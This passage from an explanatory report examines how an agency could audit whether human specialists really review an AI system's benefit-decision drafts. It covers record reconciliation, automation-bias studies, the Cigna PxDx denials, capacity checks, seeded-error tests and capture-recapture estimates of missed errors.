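An evidence grade describes the integrity of a record, not its coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with measurements that Certisyn, a verification company, made on its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn's software stopped reading a page after 8,388,608 bytes. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. Of these, 74 had returned exactly that number of bytes, and the other 8 came from compressed data cut off at the same limit. A fingerprint of a cut-off page can be correct, signed and timestamped, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

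In the same register, 298 pages changed between readings, but 294 of them kept the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes. Counting the records in the contractor's file has the same weakness, because a total of 19,400 on two different dates does not show that the records are unchanged.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would attach a statement of scope to every record that an audit's conclusions depend on. It has three fields, which the contractor could fill in for its November file like this:

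- Did the observation finish? Yes, the export ended without an error on 1 December 2026.
- What population does it come from? Review records for all decision letters sent from 1 to 30 November 2026.
- What did it exclude, and why? Nothing.

The statement of scope is separate from the evidence grade because a record can be complete but altered, or sealed but incomplete. If a file has no statement of scope, a reader should draw conclusions only about the records in it. A contractor can also fill in the statement incorrectly, so someone has to check it against another source.

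### Tracing 600 missing records

Even a small gap in the records can matter a great deal. Suppose the contractor's November file holds review records for 19,400 of 20,000 letters, leaving 3% missing. If a careful recheck found that 2% of the recorded decisions were wrong, that would be 388 errors. The other 600 cases could contain anywhere from 0 to 600 more, for a total of 388 to 988 errors, or 1.9% to 4.9% of all decisions.

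Before looking for the missing records, the agency should define the exact claim it is testing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that anyone checking a claim of this kind should first fix the policy, the cases and period, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The agency would therefore restate "a specialist checks every decision" as "a specialist approved every decision letter sent from 1 to 30 November 2026 before it was sent".

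The best independent source is the dispatch system, as long as the contractor doesn't run it, as when the agency pays a mailing house to print and post the letters. The agency's payment system would be less useful, because refusals produce no payment. Zhao gives an invented example in which an AI agent's signed and chained log contains three emails, while the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four.

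The agency can then trace the missing records in four steps:

1. Get the list of letters directly from the mailing house, with the claim number, draft version and time of each.
2. Look for a review record with the same claim number and draft version, and check that the approval came before dispatch.
3. Work in the other direction too, from each review record to a letter.
4. Investigate everything left without a match.

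The third step is necessary because comparing totals alone can miss some missing records. If 150 of the 19,400 review records matched no letter, 750 letters would have no record, but the totals would still differ by only 600.

*Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) sets out detailed rules for such comparisons. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has not been adopted as a standard. Two of its rules would help the agency. The first requires the operator to write down in advance which items the comparison will exclude, and requires the result to include how many items each exclusion removed. The second requires both sides to declare how far apart their clocks may be. Doğru reports a case in which a three-second difference made a record appear to be missing.

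Suppose that all 19,400 records match a letter and that the agency's investigation of the other 600 turns up the following:

| Letters | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | The review records exist, but the export left out the complex-claims queue | Matched |
| 320 | Logging failed for two hours; specialists had opened the drafts, but no record of their decisions survives | Undecided |
| 60 | The mailing house received each letter within five seconds of the AI system writing it | Not reviewed |

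The 220 letters show that the contractor's statement of scope was wrong, although nobody had tampered with the file. The 60 letters disprove the claim that a specialist approved every letter. One such letter would have been enough to disprove it, as Zhao points out, but supporting it requires evidence about every letter.

The 320 undecided letters do not prove that anyone skipped a review. Doğru insists that a missing record is a lack of evidence, not proof of a breach. Zhao would have the auditor name the record that could have settled the question and report its loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. The contractor should give the three numbers separately: 19,620 matched, 320 undecided and 60 not reviewed. Saying that specialists reviewed 99.7% of the letters would count all 320 undecided letters as reviewed.

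This check works only if every letter goes through the mailing house. If the contractor also sends some decisions through an online portal, the agency needs the portal's log as well. If the contractor ran the dispatch system itself, it could remove the same 600 cases from both lists, and the comparison would show no discrepancy.

### A precedent from medicines regulation

Medicines regulators have dealt with similar problems for years, because manufacturers keep the electronic records that inspectors rely on. In the United States, the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, part of 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, make it available to the regulator, and limit access to authorised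 people.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, is more flexible. Under it, manufacturers should consider keeping an audit trail of changes and deletions, based on a risk assessment. They should also document the reason for each change and review the trail regularly. A revised version was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

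The contractor could adopt most of this without cryptography. If a specialist chose the wrong reason code for claim 118204, they could correct it, and the trail would show the old code, the new one, who changed it, when and why. This is better than forbidding corrections, because people make mistakes when filling in records.

The precedent has limits. Neither set of rules requires a hash chain or an outside witness, and both depend heavily on the company's own controls and on inspections. An audit trail that meets the rules might reach only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, because the company that runs the system might be able to rewrite the trail. A trail of changes also does not reveal an entry that was false from the start and never changed.

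As of early November 2026, the EU was also drafting an Annex 22 on AI. If a manufacturer has tested a model less because a person makes the final decision, the draft would require the manufacturer to monitor that person's performance and keep records.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* how records of human review can expose an error that reviewers miss. A drug company used an AI tool to grade the risk of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each grade. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it never graded a problem above medium, although some were high-risk. Each grade had looked plausible to the team, and the error was found only when Bhandari's review compared several months of results across the sites.

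## How human review fails and what signs it leaves in the record

The drug company's quality team approved one wrong risk grade after another because each looked plausible. Even a complete and unaltered record of those approvals would have documented a failed review. Reviewers fail because they trust the system too much, get tired, have too little time or information, lack the authority to disagree, or come under pressure not to. The signs these failures leave in the record range from clear to almost nonexistent.

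In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggested otherwise. Green also thought this assumption did harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for it. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. Later experiments with language models partly support Green's pessimism about reviewers.

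### What reviewers do with wrong advice

According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A benefits specialist would make an error of commission by approving a draft that counts a tax refund as regular income, and an error of omission by overlooking a disability that the draft doesn't mention.

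In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

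These physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, more than four times the contractor's average, and knew that language models make mistakes. The trial shows that training and a fair amount of time were not enough to make up for the errors. It does not show that flawed advice is worse than none, because both groups had access to recommendations. Some of the gap may come from help the second group missed rather than from harm caused by the errors.

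Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could see the image, so a lack of evidence can't explain the drop.

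Both experiments contained far more errors than most reviewers see at work, and the review warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice. Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that physicians don't simply copy a chatbot's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who had none. However, this result doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians would have caught.

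### When review works better

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting source, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. A supporting source also raised the rate at which physicians accepted correct advice from 34% to 77%.

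The participants themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so physicians who already believed the answer may have been more inclined to see support. Even so, the contractor should be careful with drafts that cite evidence. A letter that refers to page 2 of the bank statement looks as if somebody has checked that page, even if the system misread it.

Someone relying on human review needs to know whether the reviewer improves the AI system's answers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a language model can improve a physician's answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, the physician and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

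Another trial improved the review itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating derived from three models of different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

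The difference is most likely because these physicians had a clue about each case that did not come from the system they were checking. Physicians in the Pakistani trial were given nothing to show which of the six recommendations to suspect. In the citation study, the supporting source came with the answer and made it more persuasive, whether the answer was right or wrong. The traffic light directed attention to particular cases. It would fail if the three other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure.

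The contractor could give its specialists a similar clue by having separate software add up the income on the bank statement and flag drafts with a different total. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

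### Too little time, fatigue and missing information

Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts made 560 assessments with AI support. In 67 of them, the expert first placed the sample on one side of a 25% threshold, then followed the AI system to the other. The change was from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38, with the latter making up about 7% of all assessments. This rate stayed the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right, so it is not the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice.

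In the contractor's case, harm could therefore grow unnoticed while the number of mistakes stays the same. A hurried specialist might let through as many wrong income figures as before, but with larger errors.

Fatigue is a plausible cause of poor review, but these trials provide little evidence about it. The registration of the Pakistani trial, as MedPath reproduces it, lists fatigue during long shifts among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not compare tired physicians with rested ones. The contractor's records could help because they include the time of every decision. If specialists override 3% of ordinary claims before noon and 1% after four o'clock, tiredness is one possible reason. Another is that they handle the most doubtful claims in the morning.

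Missing information is easier to trace if the record includes what the screen showed and what the reviewer opened. A specialist who sees only the draft and an income summary can check whether the two agree, but not whether the summary is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the bank statement takes 40 seconds to load, some specialists will probably stop opening it. The record would then contain thousands of approvals with the statement unopened. The remedy would be a faster file system rather than more training.

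### The Cigna denials

In 2023 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records about PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. When a patient's doctor billed Cigna for certain tests, software compared the test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, signed off on the denials in batches. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

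Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute per case. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. One former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit", and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

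Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one of the patients, a physician named Nick van Terheyden. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then took the case to an outside reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would have been poor evidence that the denials were correct.

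Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said PxDx was software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In a longer statement, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them. The system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and a doctor whose claim was denied could resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also said medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match.

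Most of this reply could be true without answering the criticism. If a denial depends only on whether two codes match, one second may be enough to confirm it. But then the medical director's signature adds no medical judgement, and presenting it as a medical review is misleading. The 94% figure concerns claims that Cigna paid without asking a doctor. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for the comparison with the benefits contractor, because in both cases software proposes a decision and a person signs it.

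Cigna's own monthly scorecards showed how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared. The doctors went through 300,000 patient files in 100 hours, an average of 1.2 seconds each, so it was clear that they could not have studied the files, even without proof that any individual denial was wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. The court allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of the plans, whose terms required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. It also allowed unfair-competition claims, Courthouse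 News reported.

Cigna then used its own records in its defense. A company medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six named patients. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict the declaration. The court found that PxDx had not processed the three patients' insurance claims, so those three could not pursue their legal claims about it.

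The case is still unresolved. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Another patient left the case on 12 August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two patients remain. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

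### Lack of authority and pressure to agree

Some reviewers have full formal authority but face consequences for using it. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Day said the nurses' files increasingly contained errors. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which avoided a likely denial. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her …* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports Day's account that managers warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal.

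Rucker and Armstrong describe a monthly spreadsheet that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors, which let them compare their case totals. A manager called it the "productivity dashboard". Day was clearing fewer cases than many colleagues, so her care showed up as low output. Cigna replied that it expects its doctors to carry out thorough, objective and independent reviews. Day was checking the work of nurses, not an AI system, but the pressure would work the same way on someone who checks software.

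Cigna also gave each task a "handle time", which in early 2022 was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took. According to Rucker and Armstrong, Day and others understood it as the maximum they should spend. An outsider who saw only the times in the review records could not tell which account was right.

Review records are a poor way to detect this kind of pressure, because they contain the overrides that people made and not those they decided against. The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged or forbade overrides would have left a long series of approvals, much like advisers who agreed with the algorithm. There may be indirect signs, such as a specialist's override rate falling from 4% to the team's average of 1% in the week after a performance meeting. Someone should then ask what happened at the meeting,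 although the specialist may simply have learned that some earlier overrides were wrong. To find out, an outsider would have to read the performance targets and speak to the specialists without their managers present.

### The capacity check

Dividing a team's review hours by the number of items it reviewed can show whether it had enough time to do what the organisation claims. The contractor's team had 960 hours for 20,000 draft letters, an average of 2.88 minutes each. An outsider can calculate this from the staffing figures and the number of letters alone, before opening any review records.

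The result means little until someone has measured how long a careful check takes. Suppose the agency times experienced specialists who are under no pressure to hurry, and finds the following:

| Type of claim | Drafts a month | Minutes per careful check | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | 14,000 | 0.5 | 117 |
| Ordinary claim | 5,000 | 5 | 417 |
| Complex claim | 1,000 | 20 | 333 |
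| Total | 20,000 | | 867 |

The contractor passes with 93 hours to spare. If 1,000 of the renewals were complex claims instead, the specialists would need 1,192 hours and the contractor would fail. The average time available would still be 2.88 minutes, so an agency that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

The 960 hours must also all be spent on review. If training, meetings and telephone calls take up a fifth of them, 768 remain, and the contractor fails even with the easier mix of claims.

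A team that passes one year may fail the next. Matthew Arthurs's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published in Insurance Thought Leadership, gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after it adopts AI, while the review team stays the same size. If the contractor's volume grew to 30,000 drafts, its specialists would have 1.92 minutes for each. The agency should therefore repeat the calculation whenever volume, staffing or the mix of claims changes.

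A team that fails the capacity check cannot have reviewed every draft carefully, but passing shows only that the team had enough time, which the specialists might have spent on something else. The opening and decision times in the records can help show how long each review took, but they need to be checked against working hours. If one specialist's times add up to 190 hours in a month with 120 working hours, drafts must have been open side by side or during breaks, and the times overstate how long the specialist spent on them.

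### Other warning signs

Each of the patterns below is a reason to ask questions, and each could have a harmless cause.

| Sign in the record | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty approvals in the same second | The specialist approved a batch unread | The specialist read each draft earlier and released them together | When the specialist opened each draft |
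| The same written reason on hundreds of cases | Copying and pasting | One fault in the software affected all of them | Whether the reason fits the evidence in a sample |
| Overrides fall as volume rises | Specialists no longer have time to find errors | The provider improved the system, or the extra cases are easy | Overrides for each type of claim and software version |
| Approvals with the evidence unopened | Specialists trust the draft | The screen already displayed the relevant page | The record of what the screen showed |
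| A specialist who never overrides | Automation bias or fear of managers | The specialist handles only routine renewals | The specialist's results on the same mix of claims as colleagues |
| Many decisions just after a minimum time | Specialists wait for a timer to run out | The minimum is close to the time a simple case needs | What the specialist did while the draft was open |

Override counts can sometimes rule out an innocent explanation for a falling override rate. Suppose the specialists made 480 overrides among 16,000 drafts in September, a rate of 3%, and 300 among 20,000 in November, a rate of 1.5%. The contractor explains that the 4,000 extra drafts were simple renewals. Even if none of the renewals needed an override, there would still have been about 480 overrides among the other drafts, for an overall rate of 2.4%. The renewals therefore don't explain why there were 180 fewer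 overrides. The software may have improved, or the specialists may have stopped checking the drafts. To find out which, the agency would need a direct test, such as placing known errors among the real drafts.

An organisation that knows which signs outsiders look for can remove them. It could vary the wording of reasons automatically, or release batch approvals a few seconds apart. The absence of suspicious patterns is therefore weaker evidence of good review than their presence is of bad review. The capacity check is harder to cheat, at least when the number of letters comes from the mailing house and the hours worked from the payroll.

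### Is the reviewer there to take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people with little control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. Like the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green makes a similar complaint about accountability, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

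A detailed review record could make this worse. Suppose a family loses its home because of a wrong refusal. The record shows that Specialist 07 approved the letter after 41 seconds without opening the bank statement. It does not show that three of the eight specialists were ill that day, so the other five each had 200 drafts to check instead of the usual 125. It also leaves out the manager who decided to send every letter on time, so anyone reading it would probably blame Specialist 07.

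This is a strong objection to records that describe only the reviewer. Records should still identify the reviewer, because outsiders need to judge whether that person was competent and had authority. The contractor should also store each day's staffing, workload and targets in the same audit trail, with the name of the manager who set them. The scorecards did something like this in the Cigna case, where the patients sued the company and not its doctors, although ProPublica published three of the doctors' names next to the number of claims each had denied.

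Reviewers can also deserve blame. If a specialist had 20 minutes for a complex claim, the full file and a manager who welcomed overrides, but still approved the draft without reading it, they could not fairly blame the contractor's staffing.

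## Measuring how many AI errors the reviewers catch

A count of overrides does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. If the contractor's specialists correctly overrode 300 of 20,000 drafts, the AI system may have got 2% of the drafts wrong, in which case the specialists caught 75% of the errors and missed 100. It may equally have got 6% wrong, in which case they caught 25% and missed 900.

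More override records would not show what share of the AI's errors the reviewers catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that the number of defects one inspector finds depends only on the error rate multiplied by the detection rate. Here, a 2% error rate with 75% detection and a 6% error rate with 25% detection both give 1.5%, as do many other pairs.

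Errors found after review narrow the range a little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether people discovered each defect during review, after review or in production, and how severe it was. If the contractor did this, and appeals exposed 60 wrong letters in addition to the 300 errors that specialists caught, the detection rate would be at most 300 out of 360, or 83%. It could be far lower, because many people who receive a wrong refusal never appeal.

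The contractor can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, rather than just set an upper limit on it, by planting a known number of errors in the drafts or by having a second person check the same drafts independently.

### How to run a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known error that a tester places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are watching, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. The UK's data protection regulator suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping". Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the people who review their AI agents'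 work in the same way. Testers have seeded faults to see what the companies' automated monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

The contractor would start by choosing the errors. Its best source is the AI system's own past mistakes, such as refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. The set should range from a €10 underpayment to a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent, and from obvious errors to subtle ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with injected errors, and almost every system did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones. A test that uses only blatant errors can therefore overstate how many errors the reviewers catch. Past mistakes are also a biased sample, because they include only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

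The set also needs to include omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but when a draft leaves out a claimant's disability, the specialist reviewing it has nothing on the screen to object to.

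Next, the contractor has to hide the errors, which airports have found difficult. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, and 34% of such images showed a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a benefits claim, the equivalent would be a payslip in the wrong typeface. Changing one fact in the draft for a real claim, and leaving the case file alone, is safer because the AI system's own errors look like that. Like airport screeners, the specialists should know that the contractor seeds errors, but not when or where. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, advises testers to keep sets of seeded errors secret and rotate them.

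No seeded letter may reach a claimant. At airports, the system notifies the screener straight away that the weapon was a projection, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The contractor's software could hold every seeded letter, whatever the specialist decides, and then return the unaltered draft to the queue. Afterwards, the contractor should label the seeded reviews in the audit trail. Otherwise, an outsider who compares the records with the mailing house's list will find 200 reviews with no matching letter, and the override rate will include overrides of errors that the AI system didn't make.

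A seeded error counts as caught only if the specialist's decision would have stopped it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist named every seeded error aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. Likewise, a specialist who corrects a misspelt name in a seeded refusal but still sends it on has not caught the seeded error.

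Finally, the contractor has to repeat the test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring again whenever the model or its supplier changes. A new team or a jump in volume is also a good reason to retest, since either could change how well reviewers check.

If software decides which drafts a person sees, the tester should plant the errors before that step. Suppose the software refers 60% of the planted errors to specialists, who catch 75% of those. The whole process then catches 45% of the planted errors, but a test confined to the specialists' queue would give a catch rate of 75%.

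### What 150 catches out of 200 show

If the specialists catch 150 of 200 seeded errors, their detection rate is 75%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 68% to 81%. At an AI error rate of 2%, a month's 20,000 drafts contain 400 errors, and the specialists would miss about 100 of them, or between 76 and 128 using the ends of the interval.

The 2% figure has to come from a separate check. Without one, the contractor can estimate the total number of errors from its ordinary overrides. If specialists made 300 correct overrides and catch 75% of errors, the AI system made about 400 errors. The estimate of escaped errors then ranges from 70 to 141, which is wider because the total number of errors is also uncertain.

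These figures assume that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. The overall result might break down like this:

| Where a specialist could spot the error | Seeded | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft itself | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| By comparing the draft with the bank statement | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| In a document that the draft doesn't mention | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 75% |

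If only 20% of the AI system's real errors are visible in the draft and the other two groups make up 40% each, the specialists will catch about 248 of 400 errors, or 62%, and miss the other 152. The contractor should therefore give the rate for each kind of error as well as the total. Even then, 200 seeded errors provide little evidence about a very rare but disastrous fault.

Differences this large occur in practice. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five medical physicists reviewed 20 radiotherapy plans that an automated system had produced. Five of the plans were based on deliberately wrong inputs. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but two of them missed every wrong margin (the extra zone around the tumour that the beam has to cover) because they never checked margins.

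A test designed to measure the whole team is not precise enough to rank its members. If each specialist reviews 25 seeded errors, one who catches 19 has a detection rate of 76%, with a confidence interval of roughly 55% to 91%. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues estimated how many images are needed to compare individuals, using 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

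Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicted reliability well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Cutting a test from 100 images to 25 makes k 0.25 and lowers the reliability from 0.7 to 0.37. If benefits specialists differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, nearly two-thirds of the variation in their scores on a test that short would be due to chance, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would often discipline someone who was not the worst at catching errors.

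Results from medicine suggest that a detection rate of 75% would be fairly ordinary. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two studies in which physicists' checks of radiotherapy plans caught 67% and 63% of errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes another in which group reviews by physicists caught 55% of simulated errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors seeded in 200 reports and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. These tasks differ too much from reviewing benefit claims for the results to set a pass mark. One of the radiotherapy studies also found that physicists' review and several other checks together caught 97% of errors before they affected a patient, so a mediocre detection rate matters less where other checks follow.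 No other check follows the contractor's review, because its letters go straight to the mailing house.

### Are seeded errors easier to catch than real ones?

Seeded tests probably overstate how many real threats reviewers catch, at least at airports. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected images of prohibited items with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests, so the seeded score does measure a relevant skill. But the screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected images to detect 90% of actual threats.

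Reviewers' familiarity with the test images may explain some of the gap. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but scores still rose over the four years, and it is unclear from the study whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. As scores bunched near the top, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per screener. Another possible cause is that reviewers suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues note that this suspicion changes how reviewers behave, so such tests plausibly overstate detection in ordinary work.

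Seeding errors can also change how many errors the specialists catch. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. Adding 200 seeded errors to a month with 400 real ones raises the share of faulty drafts from 2% to about 3%, which might make the specialists more alert to real errors as well. This would be a benefit, but the measured rate would then apply only while the seeding continues. If a contractor seeds errors only in the month before a contract renewal, the result could overstate the share of errors that its specialists catch in other months.

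The best correction is to compare reviewers' miss rates on seeded and real errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a "coincident-failure ratio" to show whether a checker tends to fail in the same places as the AI system it checks. The ratio is, in effect, the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. Suppose the specialists miss 25% of seeded errors, but a later audit of real drafts finds that they missed 40% of the AI system's own errors. The ratio is 1.6, and 160 of 400 real errors escape instead of the 100 expected from the seeded errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains no experiment, so nobody knows yet what ratio to expect for human reviewers.

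Without such an audit, an outsider should treat the seeded rate as optimistic. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, because specialists who miss half of a set of fairly easy errors are unlikely to do better on hard ones.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another specialist decides the case from the file, without seeing the AI system's draft or the first specialist's decision. The errors this review reveals are real, so nobody has to worry about whether they look realistic.

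Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors in a sample of drafts, the second finds 50, and 40 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the 60 errors the first one found, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the errors the first one missed, the 50 errors on the second list are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75 (60 × 50 ÷ 40). Together the reviewers found 70 different errors, so both missed about 5. The first reviewer caught 60 of the 75, or 80%.

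This method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again. For small samples, statisticians often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives (61 × 51 ÷ 41) − 1, or 74.9. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies Chapman's version to links in a computer-checked proof. Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. An early study by Eick and colleagues covered 13 review sessions in which the true number of defects was unknown, so it could not show how accurate the estimates were.

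The estimate of 75 errors is reliable only if the errors one reviewer misses are unrelated to those the other misses. Suppose there are 30 more errors that a specialist could find only by reading the claimants' covering letters, which neither reviewer opens. The true total is then 105, but the calculation still gives 75. The first reviewer's detection rate therefore appears to be 80% when it is actually 57%.

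The estimate can be too low even if each reviewer has some chance of catching every error. For example, if there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, each reviewer might have a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 20% chance of catching a hard one. On average each finds 55 errors, and they have 42.5 in common, so the estimate is about 71. Both lists consist mostly of easy errors, so they overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

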